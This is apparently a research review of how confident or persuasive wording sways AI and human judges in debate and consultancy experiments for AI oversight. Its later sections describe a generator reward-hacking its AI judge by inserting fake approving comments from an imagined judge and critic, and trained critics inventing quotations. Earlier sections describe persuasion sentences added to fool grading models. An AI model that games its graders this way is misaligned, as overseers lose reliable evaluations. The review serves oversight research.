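The bias against hedge words may also be fairly easy to remove. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activity over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then removed the part of the model's internal state that lay along this direction before it scored an answer. After this change, each model preferred direct answers on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers where it had not. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

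A similar correction for explicit confidence labels had mixed results. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between each model's preferred label and whether it had chosen correctly. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but, at the same strength, lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, apparently by removing useful information along with the bias. A weaker correction avoided that loss.

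### Making a whole text more assertive

Whereas EMBER inserts one phrase into each answer, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, rewrote a whole text in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge read two summaries of the same document and either chose the better one or declared a tie. In most experiments, the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so a tie was the correct answer.

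They measure anchoring as the share of the shift in verdicts that goes to the more assertive summary. Let F be the increase in the share of verdicts favouring that summary, O the increase for the other summary and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Anchoring is then F / (F + O + T). Suppose a judge originally gives each summary 45 wins out of 100, with 10 ties. After the rewrite, it gives the assertive summary 55 wins and the other 30, with 15 ties. F is 0.10, O is zero and T is 0.05, so anchoring is 0.67. Anchoring would be 1 if a single verdict switched to the assertive summary and nothing else changed, so F needs to be reported too.

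Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging:

| Judging method | Anchoring | Increase in verdicts for the assertive summary (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict with a short explanation | 0.35–0.65 | 4–11 points |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then decide | 0.90–0.96 | 8–14 points |
| Write notes with supporting quotations, then score using only the notes | 0.00–0.15 | 0–2 points |

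When the judge gave a direct verdict, assertive wording helped about as much as padding a summary with redundant text. Giving the judge a list of criteria increased this effect. The researchers think the assertive tone earned undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency. Requiring the judge to quote evidence before giving any score nearly eliminated the effect.

Part of that success may depend on allowing ties. Before the rewrite, judges that wrote notes before deciding declared a tie on roughly 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A debate judge that has to name a winner can't declare a tie when the arguments are equal. The results also have no confidence intervals and cover only summaries and small judge models, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

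These results seem to conflict with EMBER, where stating certainty outright made AI judges less likely to favour an answer. One explanation is that judges distrust an explicit "I am certain" but, like people, trust prose that leaves out qualifications.

### False authority and forceful falsehoods

In other experiments, "persuasion" covers more than tone. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took maths solutions with deliberate mistakes and added sentences meant to win over the judge. Some flattered the judge or appealed for pity, and others claimed that 93% of people agreed or that an expert had checked the solution. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5.

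The largest increases came from telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning before. Among the four judges reported in most detail, the average increase was 3.55%, or a little over a tenth of a point, counting only the cases where scores rose. Combining two techniques could raise one judge's average score on a set of problems by more than 10%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but in their results GPT-4o gave lower scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and maths benchmark. It also consistently marked solutions down for claiming that most people agreed.

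None of the seven techniques was an assertive tone. Unlike a tone, a false claim that an expert approved a solution is also something an opponent could challenge. The results for instructions given to the judge are more relevant to debate. Telling one judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the persuasive sentences became part of its reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had helped in EMBER, so developers can't assume that more deliberation always makes a judge harder to sway.

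Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a setup closer to a debate. One AI model neutrally explained the true answer to a question, while another, instructed to show no doubt, argued forcefully and emotionally for a false one. A judge read both texts, chose one and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5.

The researchers wanted a confident mistake to count for more than a hesitant one. To calculate confidence, they divided the judge's rating by 5 and multiplied it by the probability the model internally assigned to its choice. A rating of 4 and an internal probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Their main measure divides the total confidence in wrong verdicts by the total confidence in all verdicts. A judge that gets three questions right with a confidence of 0.5 each and one wrong with a confidence of 0.9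 is wrong 25% of the time but scores 37.5%.

All five models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the forceful but false argument with high confidence. Most did best when each side had 90 to 120 words. In very short texts, the true side may have lacked supporting detail, while long texts gave the false side more room for rhetoric. The models were usually less confident in their wrong verdicts than in their right ones, although the largest, Phi-4, remained fairly confident when wrong.

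This experiment can't show that forcefulness caused the mistakes, because Agarwal and Khanna did not test the same falsehoods in a calm tone. The false answers were often common misconceptions, which a small model might accept however they were worded. Each side also wrote only once, so the truthful side couldn't respond to the false one as it could in a full debate.

### Plausible explanations without the rhetoric

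Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, made the missing comparison for questions about images. Fourteen AI judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the answer.

The judges rejected 42% of wrong answers on average when given no explanation. They rejected 30% when given an ordinary explanation that made no deliberate attempt to persuade, and also 30% when given arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques. Three AI raters scored how rhetorical each argument was, and across the techniques these scores did not correlate with how much the arguments misled judges. Threats misled judges about as much as dense information did. Generic text that gave no specific support for the answer slightly increased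 rejections, so judges were responding to what the explanation claimed and not just to its presence.

Explanations also lowered the share of correct answers that judges rejected, from 23% to about 13%. Cai and colleagues therefore measured judges' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) separately from their general strictness. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and C the share of correct answers it rejects, and let z convert each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Discrimination is z(W) − z(C), and strictness is the average of z(W) and z(C). For the average rates above, an ordinary explanation lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84 but hardly changes discrimination, which goes from 0.54 to 0.61.

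This distinction may matter for debate. A debate judge must choose between two answers, each with a supporting explanation, so becoming less strict overall might do little harm. In consultancy, a less strict judge would favour whichever answer the consultant had to defend. Cai and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because their judges assessed one answer at a time.

The averages also combine judges that responded very differently. GPT-5.4's rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 35% to 27% when it saw an ordinary explanation, and the drop was usually larger in open models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

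### Making the judge answer first

Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that AI judges without an answer key assess how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is correct. In the main experiment, an AI model answered school maths problems under conditions that kept its accuracy near 20%. Training the model to satisfy its own judgements raised the judge's acceptance rate for its wrong answers from 65% to 91%.

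Stronger and more varied judges gave limited protection against wrong answers. A judge with 14 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the model that wrote the answers, accepted 77% of the wrong ones. A panel of three different models accepted 55%, even though all three had to agree. After training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly structured, with arithmetic mistakes. Zhou did not vary how confidently the answers were worded, so these results don't directly show how hedge words affect judges.

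The judge could solve 93% of the problems on its own, yet it accepted 72% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems even when told to recompute each solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was still visible.

A judge that works independently and requires an exact match will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't be fooled more often than it gets such problems wrong, which was about 7% of the time here. The 72% rate is far above that limit, so the proposed answer must have influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation.

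By the same reasoning, answering first should help only a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first made a small 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better, but still overestimated the success rate of the programs it selected by 23 percentage points, down from 38. Cai and colleagues also had judges answer before assessing a persuasive explanation, which raised the judges' rejection rate for wrong answers by only 13% in relative terms. The gain may have been modest because these judges could answer just 52% of the main set of questions correctly.

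Having the judge commit to an answer before it reads the debate is least effective as a safeguard on questions the judge can't answer alone, and those are the main questions developers want debate for. The judge could still commit to answers on smaller points that it can check, such as what a quoted passage means, before reading what either debater says about them.

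## What human and AI judges did in debate and consultancy experiments

Most tests of AI judges use a finished text that nobody challenges. Researchers have also run full debates and consultancies, with people and AI models as judges. The researchers usually recorded how confident the judges were but not how confident the debaters sounded, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether judges reward confident debaters.

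### Human experts and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue and judge. They collected 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts, plus 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued before a human judge. Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. With GPT-4, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

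GPT-4 may have been too poor a liar for an opponent to make a difference. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges did worse when GPT-4 defended the correct answer than when it defended the wrong one, getting 74% right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges noticed GPT-4's clumsy lies, but could still suspect it of lying when they hadn't caught a lie.

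To find out how dishonest consultants won, the researchers reviewed every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, sometimes several per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant. In 24%, the consultant exploited a mistaken intuition the judge had. Rhetoric and style were a factor in only 8%, or about two sessions. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater didn't use important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other. Rhetoric and style were again a factor in 8%.

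By this count, dishonest consultants won mainly by leaving things out, but the count may understate the effect of tone. A reviewer who has the story can see that a consultant omitted a crucial paragraph, but can't tell whether the judge would have decided differently if the consultant had said "probably" instead of "certainly". The researchers also reviewed only wrong verdicts, so they would have missed a debater who won by exaggerating the case for the correct answer.

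Judges were overconfident at the highest confidence levels. When they ended a human debate at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90% confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

The judges' scores suggest how many points they lost through confident mistakes. Before the penalty for extra rounds, judges of human debates averaged roughly −0.8 under the logarithmic rule, but they could have averaged −0.63 by giving 84% to their preferred answer every time. Judges of human consultancies picked the right answer 74% of the time but averaged slightly below −1, the score for never moving from 50%. Giving 74% to their preferred answer every time would have averaged −0.83. These results don't identify the source of the overconfidence, which could have been the experts' tone, their choice of quotations or the judges' own habits.

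### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the same kind of science fiction questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but AI models did all the arguing. This let the researchers vary how persuasive the arguers were. In their most effective method, a debater writes several arguments (for example, 16) for its assigned side. Another model, which has not seen the story, estimates how likely a judge would be to pick that side after reading each argument, and the debater uses the one with the highest estimate.

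The table shows how often judges were right when the arguers chose from 16 candidates each time.

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. In a tournament of 20 AI debaters, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters. Selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues think this was because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones. People judging two weaker debaters were also less accurate than people judging the strongest one.

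The rise in accuracy is good evidence for the defenders of debate. Either side can sound confident, so if selection had favoured only a confident tone, both sides would have gained about equally and accuracy would not have risen. Selection must have favoured something that the correct side had more of. But it could also have favoured a confident tone, and if both sides used one, we couldn't detect that from the judges' accuracy.

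The paper's appendices report that stronger debaters used more quotations that matched the story, preferred longer ones and invented fewer. Khan and colleagues did not count hedges or expressions of certainty. In their example of the selection step, the model gave one argument a 99.98% chance of persuading the judge and another about 95%. Both arguments were assertive, with one calling a character's attitude "palpable throughout the encounter" and the other saying that the character's behaviour "clearly" proved its point. If most candidates are this assertive, the selection step has few hedged arguments to choose from, but one example can't show whether most are.

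#### Quotations, word limits and hidden text

Three features of this experiment probably made it harder for a debater to win on style. The first was a program that compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified or unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. When they removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily.

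AI judges were most accurate when the debaters or consultants could submit only quotations. Letting them add their own prose therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. This result bears more directly on the worry about persuasive writing than any other in the paper, although prose also lets an arguer explain or misinterpret a passage. Khan and colleagues kept the prose because it was easier for people to read and closer to how people use AI models. In a survey of 16 of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

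Khan and colleagues also limited length, since their AI judge favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. They asked debaters for about 100 words per turn and rejected anything outside 70 to 150 words, while consultants could use up to 300. This stops a debater from winning by padding, but it also leaves less room for hedging. A 20-word admission of a weakness takes up a fifth of a 100-word turn, space the debater could have used for another quotation.

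Finally, the judges couldn't read the story. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4 judges the same information as the debaters, the judges were less accurate with debate than in the best result without it on nine of ten benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate had little benefit over answering directly when nothing was hidden. The 88% figure for human judges therefore partly reflects how well two opponents bring out the contents of a hidden document. Debate might work less well on a question such as whether a bridge will open by June, where everyone may know the same facts but disagree about how much weight to give them.

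Khan and colleagues also tried to stop debaters from conceding. On other datasets, debaters assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted errors in their own solutions, which the researchers attribute to training that promotes honesty. These admissions make the judge's task trivial, so they inflate accuracy without showing that debate works. The researchers chose questions with plausible wrong answers, reworded their instructions to reduce concessions, and advised others to improve debaters based on how often they win rather than how accurate the judge is. Like Carro and colleagues' rule about keeping to one line of reasoning, these measures test the judge more strictly but sacrifice some honesty.

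Human judges were underconfident in these debates, unlike the most confident judges in Michael and colleagues' study. The difference may come partly from the scale, which capped reported confidence at 95%. Judges' more confident verdicts also tended to be more accurate. In debates where judges couldn't ask questions, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. The AI judge was consistently overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, yet reported more than 98% confidence both times.

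### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people often have prior views, as they rarely do about the plot of a story. It used 121 claims, including one that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two debaters or as one consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

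Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Across 448 consultancies, it went from 61% to 60%. That average conceals large movements in both directions, depending on whether the consultant was defending the truth:

| Judge's answer before consultancy | Answer the consultant defended | Judges who ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 49% |
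| Wrong | Right | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 19% |

A consultant defending a falsehood could talk half of the judges out of a correct answer. Adding an opponent gave some protection, at least to judges with mainstream views, who switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies. For sceptics, the overall difference between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

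Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25, so judges did worse than this after consultancy and slightly better after debate. But debate judges could have scored 0.21 by reporting 70% every time. They were most overconfident when they reported confidence above 80%.

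The researchers had two AI models check the arguments for a list of persuasion strategies. Both models detected reliance on conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases for debaters and 43% to 56% for consultants. Appeals to empathy, attempts to build rapport and stories were rare. This fits the hope that an opponent pushes the argument towards evidence. But none of the reported strategies was an expression of certainty or doubt, and an arguer can cite conflicting evidence either confidently or with hedging.

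#### When people improved and models didn't

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people. Accuracy in the basic debate condition rose from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant improvement, while accuracy in consultancy ended at 49%. The comparison between the two conditions is less reliable because the debate judges happened to start about ten points lower. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and a final difference of nine points between groups that small could easily be chance.

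AI judges varied much more. The table shows their accuracy before and after they read the debates, when researchers had not told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and might abandon a right answer because of it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, which would explain why AI judges gained so much more in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where they couldn't see the stories being debated. They also think the judge may need to be weaker than the debaters but still able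 to assess their arguments, though they did not directly vary the gap in ability.

In this study, as in the others, judges were right more often when they were more confident, but their confidence ratings did not reliably match their accuracy. Of the human judges who read a debate on the claim they were judging, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could reasonably keep the confident verdicts and recheck the rest, but would be unwise to treat a rating of 85 as an 85% chance that the verdict is right.

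#### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

In these consultancies, the consultant is wrong half the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied the more ordinary case of an AI adviser that picks its own answer and is usually right. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For every question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer, updated their probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

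The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they were not simply deferring. Half of the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check, but these didn't help. That half got 73% right and the others 74%, and neither group did better than GPT-4 alone.

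Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Several said they became surer because they had found nothing to contradict the AI. But a failed search is little evidence that the AI was right if the search was unlikely to find the error, and the same is true when a weak debate opponent raises no objection. Experts who looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

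In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer similar questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could only chat with it and 73% for people who also read a short argument for each answer. Only the group limited to chatting did significantly worse than the model, but the researchers concluded that neither of their interventions had a clear overall benefit. They did not test debates with several turns.

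Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On general knowledge questions, people who ended with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the chatbot when you don't. This strategy can raise accuracy without anyone weighing an argument, but it fails when the person doesn't know the answer and the chatbot is wrong.

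### Juries, votes and discussions

If a single judge is prone to overconfidence, several judges might correct one another. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes were right 63% of the time after people read a debate, up from 43% before. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65%. These percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case weighting would have raised the number of correct groups by only two. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, pooling up to six human verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

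Judges' confidence can help because judges, unlike debaters, gain nothing by exaggerating it. An overseer could therefore give more weight to confident judges and ignore how confident the debaters sound.

Discussion did not make human judges more accurate than voting alone. When small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. Human judges' accuracy also did not change significantly when they joined a discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers.

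Carro and colleagues then ran discussions among AI judges, after instructing some to start from a true general belief about the topic and others from a false one. They tracked judges who were in the minority after the debate and counted how many changed their answer during the discussion:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who switched | Wrong minority judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
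| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges, varied models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges, varied models | 11% | 28% |

In panels made of one model, judges with the right answer gave in more often than judges with the wrong one, even though they were slightly more confident on average (81.5 out of 100 against 78.7). A simple preference for confidence does not easily explain this. But the result does not show that the AI judges found falsehoods more convincing, because the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for confidence, and judges may have followed their instructions more persistently when the instructed belief was false.

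The pattern reversed in varied panels. With seven judges, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion. Those judges differed in both their underlying model and their assigned demographic persona, so either difference could explain the gain. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% in three-judge panels of one model. The loss came mainly from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%.

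### Rhetoric in detective debates

These experiments do not control the debaters' style. Liu and colleagues varied it by rewriting one side's speeches in 64 of their 68 detective debates. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. Participants picked that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% of the time when it spoke second. The 8.6-point effect is about half of this 17-point gap because it compares rewriting one side with the usual result, not with rewriting the other side.

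The judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. The average, about 52%, is close to guessing. Style probably matters more when the evidence leaves people undecided. A judge who has just seen a decisive verified quotation may be much harder to sway with jargon.

Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between 63% and 41% as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories, and the debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The first two stories may therefore have been easier. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by Carro and others, found the opposite bias: its AI judge favoured the second speaker on subjective questions. Models in that study were also more persuasive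 when they defended what they already believed, although the judge rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer and better supported.

Biased rhetoric may be less persuasive to people who recognise it. The 30% of participants who correctly said which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

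Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who wrote about physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is a reason to test instructions that direct judges to such evidence, though they might not help, because physical evidence may have been easier to use in the stories that people would have solved anyway.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned debaters to hedge or sound certain while keeping their evidence the same. Most studies compare whole protocols. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate as a way to label rewards, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces competitive persuasion with a process that reduces disagreements to points a weaker judge can check. Liu and colleagues come closer by varying style, but none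 of their four styles was a confident tone. Lee and colleagues added phrases of certainty and doubt to answers for AI judges, but no opponent argued against those answers.

The experiment would be fairly easy to set up. In the ship example, the debaters could quote the same passages in every version, but a debater would say in some versions that the captain turned back because fuel was running low and in others that this was probably the reason. Researchers would need four versions: both debaters sound certain, both hedge, only the correct one hedges, and only the wrong one hedges. Each judge would read one version and give a probability for each answer.

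If judges reward confidence, they should do worst when only the correct debater hedges and best when only the wrong one does. If they ignore it, they should give the same probabilities in all four versions of the debate. If wording affects their certainty but not their verdicts, they should be about equally accurate whether both debaters hedge or neither does, but report more extreme probabilities when neither does.

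It is harder to test whether an opponent makes false certainty a disadvantage. If researchers keep the opponent's speeches unchanged, as Liu and colleagues did, the opponent can't point out the exaggeration. If the opponent writes a fresh reply to each version, the replies may differ in their evidence as well as in how they respond to the tone. A reasonable compromise would be to let the opponent add one sentence saying that the quoted passage doesn't justify certainty, without adding new facts. Researchers could then compare the advantage of sounding certain with and without that sentence.

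Some of the hedges should also reflect real weaknesses in the evidence. If all the hedges were random, researchers could find that judges ignore them and wrongly conclude that judges don't value calibration. Researchers could avoid this by having some debaters match their wording to the strength of each piece of evidence and others place the same number of hedges at random.

Existing studies are already large enough for the simplest test, which is whether a confident debater beats an equally matched hedging one. If the confident debater won 58.6% of the time, an advantage as large as the shift in the detective debates, about 260 people judging one debate each would give an 80% chance of detecting it. A five-point advantage would require about 780 people. Testing whether a reply removes the larger advantage entirely would require roughly 520 people who see the reply and another 520 who don't,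 more than Liu and colleagues or Carro and colleagues recruited.

An easier first step would be to use the debates that Michael and colleagues have released, in which judges reported probabilities throughout. Researchers could count the hedges in each speech and check how the judge's probability changed afterwards. Debaters probably hedge more when their case is weak, though, so a drop after a hedge could reflect the evidence rather than the wording. Comparing speeches that use similar quotations would reduce this problem, but only randomly assigning the wording would remove it.

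## What training debaters to win does to their arguments

A judge's slight preference for confident wording will rarely change the result of a single debate, but training amplifies its effect over thousands of debates by reinforcing whatever wins. Suppose a debater writes "certainly" in half its speeches and "probably" in the rest, and otherwise identical speeches win 52% of the time with "certainly" and 48% with "probably". If each round of training multiplies the odds of using "certainly" by 52/48, the word will appear in 69% of speeches after ten rounds and 98% after fifty.

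Good habits spread in the same way. If speeches that quote the source win 60% of the time and speeches without quotes win 40%, quoting reaches 98% after ten rounds. Real training is messier, but the example is a reason not to rely on early results, because a debater may pick up the most useful habits before the judge's smaller biases start to show.

### Training on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) describes an early attempt in which training Anthropic's model Claude for one-round debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had more success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Like Michael and colleagues, they used science fiction stories hidden from the judge, and they trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model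 wrote two speeches for its assigned side. Each speech's score was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer at the end of the debate, and training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring speech.

The trained debater beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, and judges became about four percentage points more accurate. Training also made consultants more persuasive. The judge sided with them about half the time, up from 36%, but did not become clearly more accurate.

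Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge read, to find out where debate's advantage came from:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Most of the advantage came from hearing a case for each answer. Judges were just as accurate when the debate ended after the opening speeches. This doesn't fit well with the theory that rebuttals keep debaters honest, although a model this small may just be bad at rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that competition still helps during training, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one.

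The debaters' use of evidence fits that suggestion. Training nearly doubled the number of words they quoted from the story. Consultants quoted 70% less, though the drop was barely significant, and nearly all the quotes in the trained consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the debaters' win rates correlated closely with those under the original judge (0.98), while the consultants' correlated only loosely (0.51). The debaters had apparently learned something more general than how to appeal to one judge, but the result would be the same if both judges favored assertive prose.

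Quoting more did not necessarily make the debaters' claims more modest. In one debate between trained copies about why a family is travelling through space, one debater says the story "explicitly" gives a missionary purpose, and the other says it "explicitly" gives a financial one. This example can't show whether they wrote this way before training.

### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

A team at Google DeepMind trained more capable models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human raters of RLHF. The same model solved a competition-style mathematics problem as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, frozen so that it could not learn from the debates.

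The judge read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Before any penalties for format or length, the generator's reward was the share of votes that the answer was correct, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The generator could choose any answer, but the critic always earned more by getting the solution rejected.

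The researchers compared debate with a baseline in which the generator faced the judge alone, in effect an open consultancy. They also trained a model directly on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result. The debate and baseline runs used the true answers only to measure progress, not for rewards.

They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth:

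MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 70 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. A judge that accepts 74 correct solutions but rejects only two wrong ones is right 76% of the time, but its MCC is 0.17. The researchers treat a falling MCC during training as a sign of judge hacking.

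In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell. In debate, the MCC went much longer without falling, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The DeepMind researchers consider it more important that accuracy did not fall afterwards, since a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. However, they trained the debaters at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and used only about half of each batch to train the generator, so slower training may explain part of the delay in judge hacking.

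Their results may also explain why a persuasive habit can spread widely. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems was smaller when the rewards came from an AI judge than when they were based on true answers. The researchers think this is because a judge makes similar errors on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. A debater that learns to sound sure could likewise do so on almost any question.

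### What the players learned to write

Without a critic, the generator learned to add favourable reviews of its own solutions, written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the comments included "The judge is convinced".

In one late solution, the generator had to count the possible orders in which a secretary, who always types the top letter in a pile, could type the letters left after lunch. It answered 128, but the correct count is 704. It had assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first, although letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive later. The generator also imagined a critic who "can't find flaws" and a judge who found the logic clean, and added "Confident. I'm right." The real judge accepted the solution.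 During baseline training, the judge's explanations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When the generator faced a critic, it no longer showed these habits late in training, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It often conceded early in training but rarely later.

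The critic's instructions made little difference to whether it conceded. Critics told to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as critics told to make the strongest case against every solution. The model could still learn to recognise correct solutions. When a separate experiment rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this reasonably well. It stopped conceding in debates because conceding lowered its reward.

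Two of the paper's examples show that a critic can sound certain whether or not it is right. In one, the critic correctly objects that the generator's proposed minimum can't be reached, and in the other it attacks an entirely correct solution. Both times the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its instructions. The judge works through the mathematics and reaches the right verdict in both cases.

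A post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes critics arguing much more crudely, using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject solutions for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Critics facing the weakened judge often made up quotations. When the researchers let the generator reply, it also used capitals and accusations. Despite this behaviour, the weakened judge assessed solutions better with the extra round than without it, and the generator became more accurate.

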